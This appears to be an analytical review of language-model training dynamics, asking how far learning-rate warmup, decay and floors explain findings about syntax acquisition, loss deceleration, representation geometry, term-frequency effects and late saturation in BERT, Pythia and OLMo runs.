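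The low final learning rate can't be the whole reason why the subspaces had become so stable by the end of the run. From step 1,000 to 2,000, the cumulative learning rate grows by the equivalent of 150 steps at the peak rate, and from step 9,000 to 10,000 by 950, yet the angle hardly changed. If the rate decays linearly to zero, the last 100,000 steps add the equivalent of about 2,500. The weights could have moved further between the last two checkpoints than between any two in the steep period, but the subspaces turned less.

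#### Steps or tokens?

The new runs may also have used much less text per step than the originals. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built their training data from pairs of single sentences, averaging about 52 tokens per pair. They count 133 million tokens in the first 10,000 steps, whereas full sequences of 512 tokens would give 1.3 billion. They estimate that the original runs had the same lower count, but Sellam and colleagues chose 512-token sequences partly to expose the model to more tokens.

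If the original sequences were mostly full, the two sets of runs reached similar probe scores at the same step after very different amounts of text. That would suggest the number of updates, or the cumulative learning rate, matters more than the number of tokens. But the two sets can only be compared from step 20,000 to step 40,000, when many scores had nearly levelled off and would have agreed anyway.

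### Syntax in the attention heads

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for syntax in the attention heads instead. In a dependency parse, almost every word has a parent, the word it modifies. In "old bridges", the parent of "old" is "bridges". Some of BERT's heads specialize in one kind of relation and attend mainly between a word and its parent. They call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

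To measure it, they let each head guess the parent of each word. The guess is the word with the strongest attention in either direction:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\left(\alpha^{(h)}_{ij},\ \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention from word $i$ to word $j$. For each kind of relation, they kept the most accurate head. The unlabeled attachment score is the percentage of words whose parent these heads identify correctly. This method doesn't train a classifier, so the score can't be inflated by a probe that has memorized the labels.

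They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

They dated each change to the step $t^*$ at which its curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\ \big(f(t+\Delta) + f(t-\Delta) - 2f(t)\big)$$

This finds the start of a rapid rise, so the date doesn't depend on a chosen score, but it does depend on the interval $\Delta$.

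In all three baseline runs, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise rapidly later in the drop.

#### The schedule during the drop

Chen and colleagues used the same peak rate, warmup and batch size as the MultiBERTs, but planned for one million steps instead of two million. They analysed only the first 300,000 steps because training later became numerically unstable. With their linear decay, the learning rate falls from about 99% to 98% of its peak during the drop in loss. They argue convincingly that a sudden change in the rate can't have caused the drop.

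They also plotted the scores against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The sudden changes appeared on all of these scales, so unusually fast movement of the weights does not fully explain them.

This explains more about the suddenness than about the date. A longer warmup could delay a sudden change without making it sudden. If the drop starts at a fixed cumulative learning rate, doubling the warmup would move its start from step 20,000 to step 25,000. Chen and colleagues also concede that the sudden changes might disappear with a different architecture or optimizer settings.

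#### Same warmup, different date

The best evidence that warmup alone doesn't set the date comes from their comparison with the MultiBERTs. They ran the same tests on the five public runs and found that the attachment score had already levelled off by step 20,000, the step at which it began to rise in their own runs. Most of the BLiMP improvement also seems to have come before that step.

Both sets of runs warmed up for 10,000 steps to the same peak, and at step 20,000 their learning rates differed by less than 1% of the peak. Something other than the learning rate must have caused the difference in timing. Chen and colleagues used different software, different hardware and a different copy of Wikipedia, and they don't determine which of these mattered.

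The MultiBERTs checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the attention structure formed before or after step 10,000. The early rise in *Subspace Chronicles* doesn't settle this, because its dependency probe predicts the kind of relation a word has to its parent, while the attachment score tests whether an attention head can find the parent. A model could encode that "old" is an adjectival modifier before any attention head reliably connects it to "bridges". Researchers could date both changes in the same runs by measuring the attachment score on the extra checkpoints from *Subspace Chronicles*.

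### Suppressing and promoting the structure

Chen and colleagues also changed how much attention structure the models developed. They added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head between $x_i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention and suppresses the structure, and a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. In some runs, $\lambda$ was positive only at the beginning and was then set to zero.

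The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for BLiMP.

| Run | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

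When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the attachment score nor the BLiMP score showed a clear sudden rise. Promoting the structure hardly changed the BLiMP score and made the loss much worse. The structure therefore seems necessary for the usual jump in grammatical ability, but forcing a model to have more of it doesn't help much.

An intervention like this is better evidence about cause than a date. In a single run, the attention structure, the grammatical ability and the training step all increase together, so any of them could appear to explain another. In the intervention, the suppressed and baseline models have the same learning rate at every step, so a difference between them can't come from the schedule. Comparing finished models would have missed the connection, because Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and BLiMP among the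 25 MultiBERTs.

The runs with brief suppression also show that the date can move even when the learning-rate schedule stays the same. Suppressing the structure briefly made it appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty was gone. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and long enough suppression prevented the sudden rise.

The intervention could slow learning in general. Its extra term changes every gradient, and since Adam limits the size of each update, part of each step goes towards reducing attention instead of predicting words. That can't be the only effect, because the suppressed models' loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, earlier than the baseline's. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models learned to use distant context instead, and acknowledge that the penalty may also affect something closely related to the structure.

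The effect of release timing is harder to separate from the schedule. A model released at step 3,000 resumes ordinary training at 30% of the peak learning rate, and one released at step 6,000 resumes at 60%. Models released around step 6,000, during the early fall in loss, performed worst. The rising rate alone is unlikely to explain this, because models released later, at a higher rate, did better. Only runs with a different warmup could show whether step 6,000 would still be the worst time to release a model.

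### One million steps or two?

The planned length of a run has little effect on events at step 20,000 but a large effect on comparisons between later checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues compared MultiBERTs after one and two million steps by fine-tuning and testing each model on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Task | After 1 million steps | After 2 million steps | p value |
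|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 84.4% | < 0.001 |
| RTE | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.141 |
| MRPC | 86.1% | 86.0% | 0.564 |

The p values come from the Multi-Bootstrap method, which repeatedly draws both training seeds and test examples at random with replacement and recalculates the difference. Only the gain on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

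Sellam and colleagues don't say whether the one-million-step models completed their own learning-rate decay, but their description strongly suggests that these models are checkpoints from the two-million-step runs. They write of "checkpoints at 1M steps", compare one and two million steps on exactly the five seeds that have intermediate checkpoints, and describe what happens if training continues to two million steps. But they also refer to a training procedure with "the default 1M steps", which could mean a separate, shorter run.

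If the models were taken partway through the longer runs, their learning rate was still about half its peak, assuming the default linear decay. Part of their deficit on MNLI could then come from the unfinished decay, and the comparison would not show how much a second million steps adds to a model that has completed its decay. Bergsma and colleagues expect a run stopped partway to be worse than a shorter run that completes its schedule.

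The models stopped mid-decay would have a higher cumulative learning rate than finished ones, equivalent to about 750,000 steps at the peak rate compared with 500,000. Their weights would have had more opportunity to move but no final period at a low rate. Fine-tuning might partly make up for that missing period, because it trains the whole model again at a rate no higher than the one at which pretraining was interrupted. The unfinished decay may therefore affect GLUE scores less than it affects the pretraining loss.

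A researcher could check the origin of these models by fine-tuning the public checkpoints at step 1,000,000 and comparing the scores. But someone would have to train models for one million steps, with a learning-rate decay that ends there, to measure the benefit of longer training.

### What the seeds can show

Some properties vary much more than others between pretraining seeds. For one measure of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues found correlations from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. The probe curves in *Subspace Chronicles* differ little between the five seeds, so the models learn the same information at about the same time, although the subspaces that encode it are almost at right angles from one seed to another.

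All of these seeds used the same warmup, so comparing them can't show how the dates depend on it, and their agreement can make a date look more reliable than it is. Chen and colleagues' three baseline runs agree with each other, as do the five MultiBERTs runs, but the attention structure forms at different times in the two groups.

The small spread would make a modest shift easy to detect in a direct test. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues needed around 50 hours to train a model for 40,000 steps. Someone could repeat those runs from the same starting weights with warmups of 5,000 and 20,000 steps. If learning tracks the cumulative learning rate, the models would reach the level of part-of-speech learning now seen at step 10,000 at about step 7,500 with the short warmup and step 14,100 with the long one. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would be frequent enough to show the difference.

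## Which mid-training changes could come from the falling rate?

After warmup, the learning rate in a cosine or linear schedule only falls. A lower rate makes the weights move and scatter less, which should reduce the loss and make the model look more stable. The falling rate could plausibly cause some later changes but is unlikely to cause others.

Four reported changes occur at different points as the learning rate falls: the loss starts to fall more slowly soon after the rate peaks, the geometry of representations changes, term frequency has a growing effect in the middle of the Pythia runs, and small models decline near the end.

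### A slowdown at a constant rate

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, plotted loss against training steps with logarithmic scales on both axes. The loss falls along a fairly straight line, bends, and continues along a much flatter one. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

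where $t_d$ is the step of the bend, $L_d$ the loss there, and $r_d$ the steepness of the second line. In their 144-million-parameter model, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 14% before the bend and by about 1.6% after it.

A slowdown like this can occur without a falling rate. Mircea and colleagues trained six models with a 2,000-step warmup and then held the rate constant up to step 262,144. The slowdown began between steps 4,600 and 6,000, while the rate was at its peak.

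They then repeated the runs with a cosine decay.

| Model | Bend, constant rate | Bend, cosine decay | Final loss, constant rate | Final loss, cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 5,198 | 3.88 | 3.86 |
| 37M | 5,900 | 5,029 | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 4,808 | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 4,712 | 2.99 | 2.92 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3,921 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3,653 | 2.80 | 2.69 |

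The bend appears 12% to 26% earlier with decay than without it. The learning rate can't have caused a real shift of that size, because the two versions of each model had almost identical schedules up to the bend. With a cosine this long and a floor at 10% of the peak, the rate at step 5,900 is still 99.95% of its peak.

The more likely cause is how the date is calculated. Mircea and colleagues fit one curve to the whole run. Learning-rate decay lowers the loss late in the run, which makes the curve's second line steeper and moves its crossing with the first line to an earlier step. In the same tables, the bends for two public models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, also moved about 16% earlier, although the runs appear to be the same in both tables. An onset date taken from a fitted curve can therefore depend on the learning rate long after the event.

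OLMo-7B is further evidence that the slowdown can happen without a falling rate. Its warmup lasted 5,000 steps, and in the first set of fits its bend is at step 4,600, when the rate was at 92% of its peak and still rising. Mircea and colleagues suspect that the long warmup is why OLMo-7B bends later than the smaller OLMo-1B, which bends at step 3,700 after a 2,000-step warmup. The cumulative clock is consistent with this, since with a 2,000-step warmup OLMo-7B would have reached the cumulative rate at which it bends by about step 3,100.

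The timing of the bend does depend on other training settings. When Mircea and colleagues raised the 144M model's batch size from 0.5 to 4 million tokens, the bend moved only from step 6,000 to step 4,893, but from about 3 billion tokens to about 20 billion. The number of steps therefore predicts the bend much better than the amount of text. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with Muon moved the bend from step 5,650 to step 1,569.

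Their explanation is that examples begin to compete, so that an update that improves the prediction of some tokens makes others worse. They call this zero-sum learning and measure it with

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. If every token improves, $D$ is 0. If one token improves by 1 and another worsens by 0.9, $D$ is about 0.95. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes overall progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5.

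Some of this conflict could be scatter, since a high constant rate also pushes individual losses up and down. The cosine runs partly fit this idea, because their loss fell faster after the bend and the improvement in final loss grew with model size, from 0.02 to 0.11. But every cosine run still had the bend, so the high rate can explain only part of the slowdown.

### Three phases of geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's representations use. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2, collected the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each text, and calculated how the variance of these states divides among directions. Their main measure, RankMe, is

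$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If two directions have half of the variance each, RankMe is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

RankMe fell quickly, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". In the second phase, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short word sequences in its training data. In the third, this match levelled off or weakened slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

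They say the first phase coincides with the rise in the learning rate, hence the name "warmup". The other two phases come after the peak, and how far the rate had fallen by the start of the third depends on when that phase began. In Pythia, a third phase that began before step 39,000 would have started at 85% of the peak rate or more, and one that began after step 91,000 at less than 40%.

The best evidence that the phases don't need a schedule comes from a small mathematical model. It has a matrix of features $F$, with one row per example, and a readout $W$, and it trains by gradient descent on the same kind of loss as a language model:

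$$\dot F = -\eta\, A W^\top \qquad\qquad \dot W = -\eta\, F^\top A$$

The dots stand for change over time, and $A$ contains the prediction errors. All three phases appeared in this model when some classes were more frequent than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions. The third phase disappeared when Li and colleagues removed either condition, but the first two remained.

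These equations have no warmup or decay. The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies both, so doubling it only makes the model follow the same path twice as fast. A schedule would therefore change when each phase begins, but it could not create a phase or reverse the order, an implication that Li and colleagues don't discuss. The initial collapse would occur even at a constant rate, so the name "warmup" suggests a closer link to the schedule than the evidence supports.

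But the small model leaves out batch noise and Adam. It also assumes that learning one example never changes the output for another, whereas Mircea and colleagues found such interference in language models.

The falling rate could contribute to the third phase by reducing noise in the weights. If that noise spreads the representations over many weak directions, a falling rate would remove some of the spread, and RankMe would fall even if the model learned nothing new. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues report signs of a further expansion and compression late in OLMo-2-7B's run, and a steadily falling rate would not obviously make RankMe rise again.

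In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with various batch sizes, weight decays, peak rates and floors. The effective rank of the last layer's representations differed little between these settings. But they compared finished models, so the timing of a phase might still depend on the schedule.

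Li and colleagues checked their phases across datasets, text lengths, sample sizes and layers, but did not train the same language model on two schedules. Comparing Pythia with OLMo 2 is only a partial substitute. Li and colleagues list a cosine decay for Pythia and a linear one for OLMo 2, whereas *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes both as cosine. Li and colleagues also list learned position embeddings for Pythia, although Biderman and colleagues used rotary ones, so their list may not be reliable on the schedules either.

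Geometry is less strongly linked to ability than to time. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on science questions has a correlation of −0.885 with RankMe across checkpoints. But any two quantities that trend in opposite directions during a run will be negatively correlated, and the learning rate is also falling. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

### Term frequency in Pythia

After step 65,000, accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begins to correlate with term frequency, which Biderman and colleagues call a "phase change".

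One task was multiplication, with questions of the form "What is 24 times 7?" The first number was between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. They counted how often each first number had occurred in the text the model had seen so far, then subtracted the accuracy for the rarest tenth of these numbers from the accuracy for the most frequent tenth.

The next table gives this gap in percentage points for prompts with four worked examples. It also shows how far the learning rate had fallen, and how many steps at the peak rate would give the same cumulative rate as the steps since the previous row. Both learning-rate columns are for the cosine schedule that reaches its floor at the last step.

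| Step | Rate, % of peak | Equivalent steps at peak rate | Gap, 1B | Gap, 2.8B | Gap, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 99 | – | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 85 | 24,200 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 62 | 19,300 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 37 | 12,800 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 17 | 6,800 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 10 | 3,200 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

These numbers show a gradual rise, not a phase change after step 65,000. The 2.8B model's gap was half its final size by step 39,000, and the 12B model made more than half of its total gain before step 65,000. Each tenth contains about 500 questions, so chance can easily move the gap by three points, but not by twenty.

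The gap can't be larger than the accuracy on the frequent numbers, so it must be small while a model is bad at multiplication. A gap of 66 points means the 2.8B model got at least 66% of the questions with frequent numbers right. Much of the rise may therefore reflect the model learning to multiply, starting with the numbers it has seen most often. The gap also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the 2.8B model's gap never exceeded 11 points, while the 12B model's grew from 5.4 to 42.2.

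The strongest evidence for a schedule effect comes from steps 91,000 to 117,000. The 2.8B model's gap grew by 20 points in that interval, although the learning rate was so low that the interval was equivalent to only 6,800 steps at the peak learning rate. The model made a similar gain between steps 13,000 and 39,000, an interval equivalent to 24,200 steps at the peak rate. The 12B model shows the same pattern less strongly. An answer counts only if it is entirely correct, so a model whose weights fluctuate less could score higher without having learned much more.

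But Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models for this test, and those begin their second pass through the data in the same interval, near step 98,700. The late jump could come from repeated text, the falling rate or ordinary learning. Testing the standard 12B model at the same six steps would help show whether repeated text was responsible.

A falling learning rate isn't enough to produce a large gap. The 1B model's rate fell by the same proportion as the 2.8B model's and ended close to the rate the 2.8B model had at step 117,000, but the 1B model's gap stayed below 13 points throughout.

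The 2.8B model's gap didn't grow between the last two checkpoints, when the rate was lowest. This may be because the weights had almost stopped moving, so it doesn't rule out a schedule effect. A falling rate should reduce scatter and so raise the score, but if the training library cut the cosine off at the floor, the rate didn't fall at all in that interval. Even on the other curve, the interval contains only 4% of the run's cumulative rate.

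A better test would be to continue training checkpoints at a constant rate. *Latent Taxonomies* does this to compare how models from different points in pretraining extend what they learn about one thing to related things. It trains checkpoints of Pythia-160M further at a single rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, so that their original position on the schedule doesn't affect how fast they learn. Some effects of the schedule remain, because the late checkpoints have already been through most of the decay and their rate jumps to as much as five times its previous value.

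For the term-frequency finding, a researcher could resume the 2.8B model from step 65,000 and hold its learning rate at 62% of the peak. If the gap still grew to about 66 points by step 117,000, the falling rate would not be needed to explain the finding. Biderman and colleagues resumed four other Pythia models from saved optimizer states in their study of gender bias, so the suite was designed for this kind of experiment.

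### Late decline in small models

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) describe how some small models get worse late in pretraining and then plateau, which they call saturation. In the last fifth of a Pythia run, when the learning rate is below 20% of its peak, a change like this could easily look like an effect of the schedule.

Godey and colleagues explain it by the width of the models. Suppose $H$ contains the hidden states for many contexts, one per row, and $W$ is the readout, with one row per token. The scores for all tokens in all contexts are

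$$S = H W^\top$$

If the hidden states have $d$ dimensions, the rank of $S$ is at most $d$. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which raises the limit to $d + 1$. The probabilities of real text have a much higher rank, so a narrow model can only approximate them, a limitation known as the softmax bottleneck. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

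Godey and colleagues found that models with fewer than 1,000 dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations late in pretraining. In Pythia's original suite, only the 70M and 160M models are that small. The 160M model has 768 dimensions, and the 410M model has 1,024.

The model's width is the same at every step, so it can more easily explain why the model stops improving than why it gets worse at a particular time. The learning rate does change during training, but lowering it usually reduces scatter, which should lower the loss and hide some of the decline. The falling rate could explain the plateau, because once the rate is near its floor, the weights can hardly move, and performance would stay roughly the same whatever level it had reached.

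Kulkarni and colleagues report that Pythia-14M's loss gets worse at the end of its run, while the effective rank of its readout drops sharply. (Effective rank is the same entropy measure as RankMe, applied here to the singular values of a weight matrix.) They trained an OLMo model to match Pythia-14M's configuration, except for one difference in architecture, and neither its loss nor its effective rank deteriorated.

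They describe the training conditions as the same. If those conditions include the schedule, this result counts against both explanations, because a model with the same width and falling rate did not decline. In another OLMo-14M run, with less text and a smaller batch, the effective rank fell much lower but the loss didn't get worse, so a low-rank readout is not enough to cause saturation.

The remaining difference in architecture is that Pythia computes attention and the feed-forward part of each layer in parallel, while OLMo computes them one after the other. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel design contributes to the decline. Biderman and colleagues used it for all Pythia sizes, even though it is generally not recommended below 6 billion parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that Pythia-14M's spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, was much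 higher than in their models. No one has directly tested either idea.

*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty runs, also reports saturation in the smaller models, so the decline isn't peculiar to a single Pythia run. But comparing seeds and sizes can't show whether a small Pythia model would still decline if the learning rate were held constant. The OLMo comparison suggests that learning-rate decay isn't enough to cause the decline by itself, though the decline may still depend on it.

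### How much convergence would the schedule produce?

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) tried to explain saturation by how layers settle during training. They used CKA to compare each layer's activations with those at the last checkpoint in deduplicated Pythia models of five sizes, from 70M to 2.8B. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention. In the 70M and 160M models it was around 0.5, and many of their layers reached their final state only near the end of training.

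The falling learning rate could affect how similar the checkpoint at 20% of training is to the final model, even though the rate is still at 92% of its peak at that point. The similarity depends partly on how far the weights move afterwards, and the later fall in the rate reduces that movement.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Imagine weights that learn nothing. They start at zero, and each step moves them in a new random direction by a distance proportional to the learning rate. In many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up:

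$$Q(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \eta_s^2$$

The steps after $t$ are also at right angles to the position at $t$, so the cosine similarity between that position and the final one is

$$\frac{Q(t)}{\sqrt{Q(t)\,Q(T)}} = \sqrt{\frac{Q(t)}{Q(T)}}$$

The table gives this similarity for Pythia's run length and warmup.

| Share of training | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate after warmup | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
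| Cosine decay to 10% of the peak | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

With a cosine decay, the wandering weights look two thirds converged after 20% of training and almost fully converged halfway through. These numbers can't be subtracted from the CKA scores, because CKA compares activations instead of weights. But they show that a curve that rises early and flattens later isn't good evidence that learning has finished.

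The decay is a much weaker explanation for the difference between model sizes. Multiplying every learning rate by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so this calculation gives the same curve for the 70M and 2.8B models. It also gives the same curve for every layer, but Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that earlier layers converge first at every model size.

The peak rate may still matter. Real weights start from random values, not from zero, and the 70M model's peak is more than six times the 2.8B model's, so its weights can move much further from where they started. The larger model could look closer to its final state partly because it kept more of its random starting weights. Diehl Martinez and colleagues included step 0 in their comparison, and a high similarity between the larger model's untrained and final states would suggest this.

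Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers whose weights and gradients have a high effective rank tend to converge early. For the weights that write the output of attention, the correlation is 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model, although the 70M model has only six layers. The correlation is weaker for the feed-forward weights, at 0.63 in the 70M model and 0.11 in the 2.8B model. The falling rate alone can't produce this difference between layers either. They note that the result is a correlation, and that only an experiment that raises a layer's effective rank could show whether doing so makes the layer converge sooner.

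## What does the final learning rate change?

In Pythia's first release, v0, the learning rate of the 6.9B and 12B models decayed to zero instead of to 10% of its peak. The weights can move much less near the end of a run that decays to zero, even though the two schedules look similar on a plot. The table gives the cumulative learning rate over the last part of each run, as the equivalent number of steps at the peak rate. The last column applies if the training library cut the cosine off at the minimum learning rate instead of scaling it to end there.

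| | Decay to zero (v0) | Decay to 10%, scaled | Decay to 10%, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 29,000 steps | 980 | 3,780 | 2,900 |
| Last 10,000 steps | 41 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| Last 5,000 steps | 5 | 505 | 500 |

In v0, the last 5,000 steps of the 12B model covered more than 10 billion tokens but could move the weights only about as far as five steps at the peak learning rate.

### What the rerun of Pythia covered

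After retraining the suite, Biderman and colleagues repeated all their analyses and evaluations. They report that, as they expected, the changes had no significant effect on their findings. The evaluations were eight common language benchmarks, and the analyses were three case studies on gender bias, memorization and term frequency. All of these score a model's output, and none uses a probe or looks for a circuit, so they can't show whether the two versions have the same internal mechanisms. The paper also gives results only for the retrained models, so readers can't see how closely the versions agreed.

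The gender-bias study should be especially sensitive to the learning-rate floor. Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (about 10,000 steps) before the end, using the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This turned the 6.9B model's bias on one benchmark from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical. Under v0's schedule, the cumulative learning rate over those 10,000 steps would have been about one twenty-fifth as large. If the bias reversed in v0 too, a very small movement of the weights was enough to reverse it, which would make the v0 scores worth publishing.

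A similar question arises for the memorization study, which counts a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. In the 12B model, memorized sequences were spread evenly over training. But text from the last 5,000 steps of v0 hardly changed the weights. If the v0 model memorized as much of that text as of earlier text, it probably learned those passages from copies elsewhere in the data. Those steps are only 3.5% of the run, though, so a statistical fit to the whole run could miss a drop in memorization there.

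### The two versions as a natural experiment

Besides the floor and some batch sizes, the retraining added Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention that should alter the results only through rounding. The changes affected different models:

| Models | Batch size | Floor | Flash Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, 1B, 2.8B | same | same | added |
| 160M, 410M, 1.4B | 4M tokens, then 2M | same | added |
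| 6.9B, 12B | same | zero, then 10% of peak | added |

For the 6.9B and 12B models, the learning-rate floor is the only listed change that should matter much. The 70M, 1B and 2.8B models can serve as controls, because they show how much two runs differ when the batch size and the floor stay the same. This comparison needs no new training. Suppose a circuit test gives both 12B versions the same score at step 50,000 but different scores at step 143,000, while the two 2.8B versions agree at both steps. The floor would then be the most likely cause of the difference between the 12B versions.

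The v0 checkpoint labels can mislead because batch size differs between models. EleutherAI relabelled the 160M, 410M and 1.4B checkpoints to match the others, so "step1000" for the 1.4B model comes from training step 500. Checkpoints with the same label were therefore trained on the same amount of text, but the number of updates can differ. The v0 model card for the 6.9B model describes the relabelling and lists the peak learning rate, but not the floor.

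Comparing the two versions is most useful for studying late changes, when their learning rates differ more. At step 65,000, the v0 rate is 58% of its peak, compared with 62% on the current suite's scaled curve. By step 117,000, the rates are 8% and 17% of peak. The 12B model's term-frequency gap would be a good first test because it keeps growing to the end of the current run. If the falling learning rate helps widen the gap, the v0 model might show a larger gap at late checkpoints.

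### Two changes at once in OLMo

Pythia trains on the same kind of data until the end. Many newer models, including LLM-jp-4, switch to new data in a stage called mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a falling learning rate as a key part of this stage, alongside the new data.

OLMo 2 went through such a stage. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes a slow cosine decay over 4 to 6 trillion tokens, followed by a short, steep linear one. The 7B model's second stage lasted 50 billion tokens, roughly 1% as long as the first. Its data included encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, instructions with answers, synthetic mathematics and the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

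If the model solves more mathematics problems after this stage, the new data are an obvious explanation. A change in something like subject-verb agreement is harder to explain. The edited text might have taught the model to be more consistent, or the falling rate might have reduced the scatter in its weights. The new data and the falling rate begin at the same step, so the checkpoints can't be used to separate their effects. That would require a run that lowers the rate on the old data or keeps it constant on the new data.

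Weight averaging is a third possible cause. OLMo 2's developers ran the second stage three times for the 7B model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. Averaging by itself removes some scatter. A researcher who compares the last checkpoint of the first stage with the released 7B model therefore measures the combined effects of the learning rate, the data and the averaging. The researcher can avoid the effect of averaging by using one of the individual runs, or the 1B model, which kept the weights of a single run.

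#### Morphology and semantics

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compare development in Pythia and OLMo 3. They describe OLMo 3's training as three stages, for language, reasoning and long texts. But their plots of word forms and embeddings are labelled "Stage1", so the dates they read from these plots appear to come from before the later stages. The study still shows how the end of a model's training can affect a much earlier date.

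For morphology, they compared the probability of a correct word form with that of an incorrect one. After "I love", for example, a model should give "books." a higher probability than "book." The full stop is included because "book" alone could be the start of "book clubs". In Pythia, the ratio of the two probabilities began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. In OLMo 3, it levelled off between 10 and 100 billion. By then the correct form was about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect one in both.

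For semantics, they measured the cosine similarity between a word's embedding (the vector that represents it) at each checkpoint and its embedding at the last one:

$$s(t) = \frac{e_t \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}$$

In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it levelled off at about 2 trillion. The paper concludes that models acquire morphology before semantics.

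Every score uses $e_T$, the embedding at the end of the run, so even a random walk would produce rising scores, as in the earlier comparison with CKA. The morphology test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the last checkpoint. The next table gives the random walk's similarity to its end point at selected token counts of a Pythia run.

| Tokens | 1B | 10B | 30B | 100B | 200B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
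| Cosine decay to 10% of the peak | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Constant rate after warmup | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

On a logarithmic token scale, the cosine row is nearly flat up to 1 billion tokens, rises steeply, and levels off after 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe a similar course for semantics in Pythia. The curve for real embeddings would start higher, and the calculation doesn't cover differences between words. But it shows that the measure would produce a late "semantic plateau" even in a model that learned no semantics.

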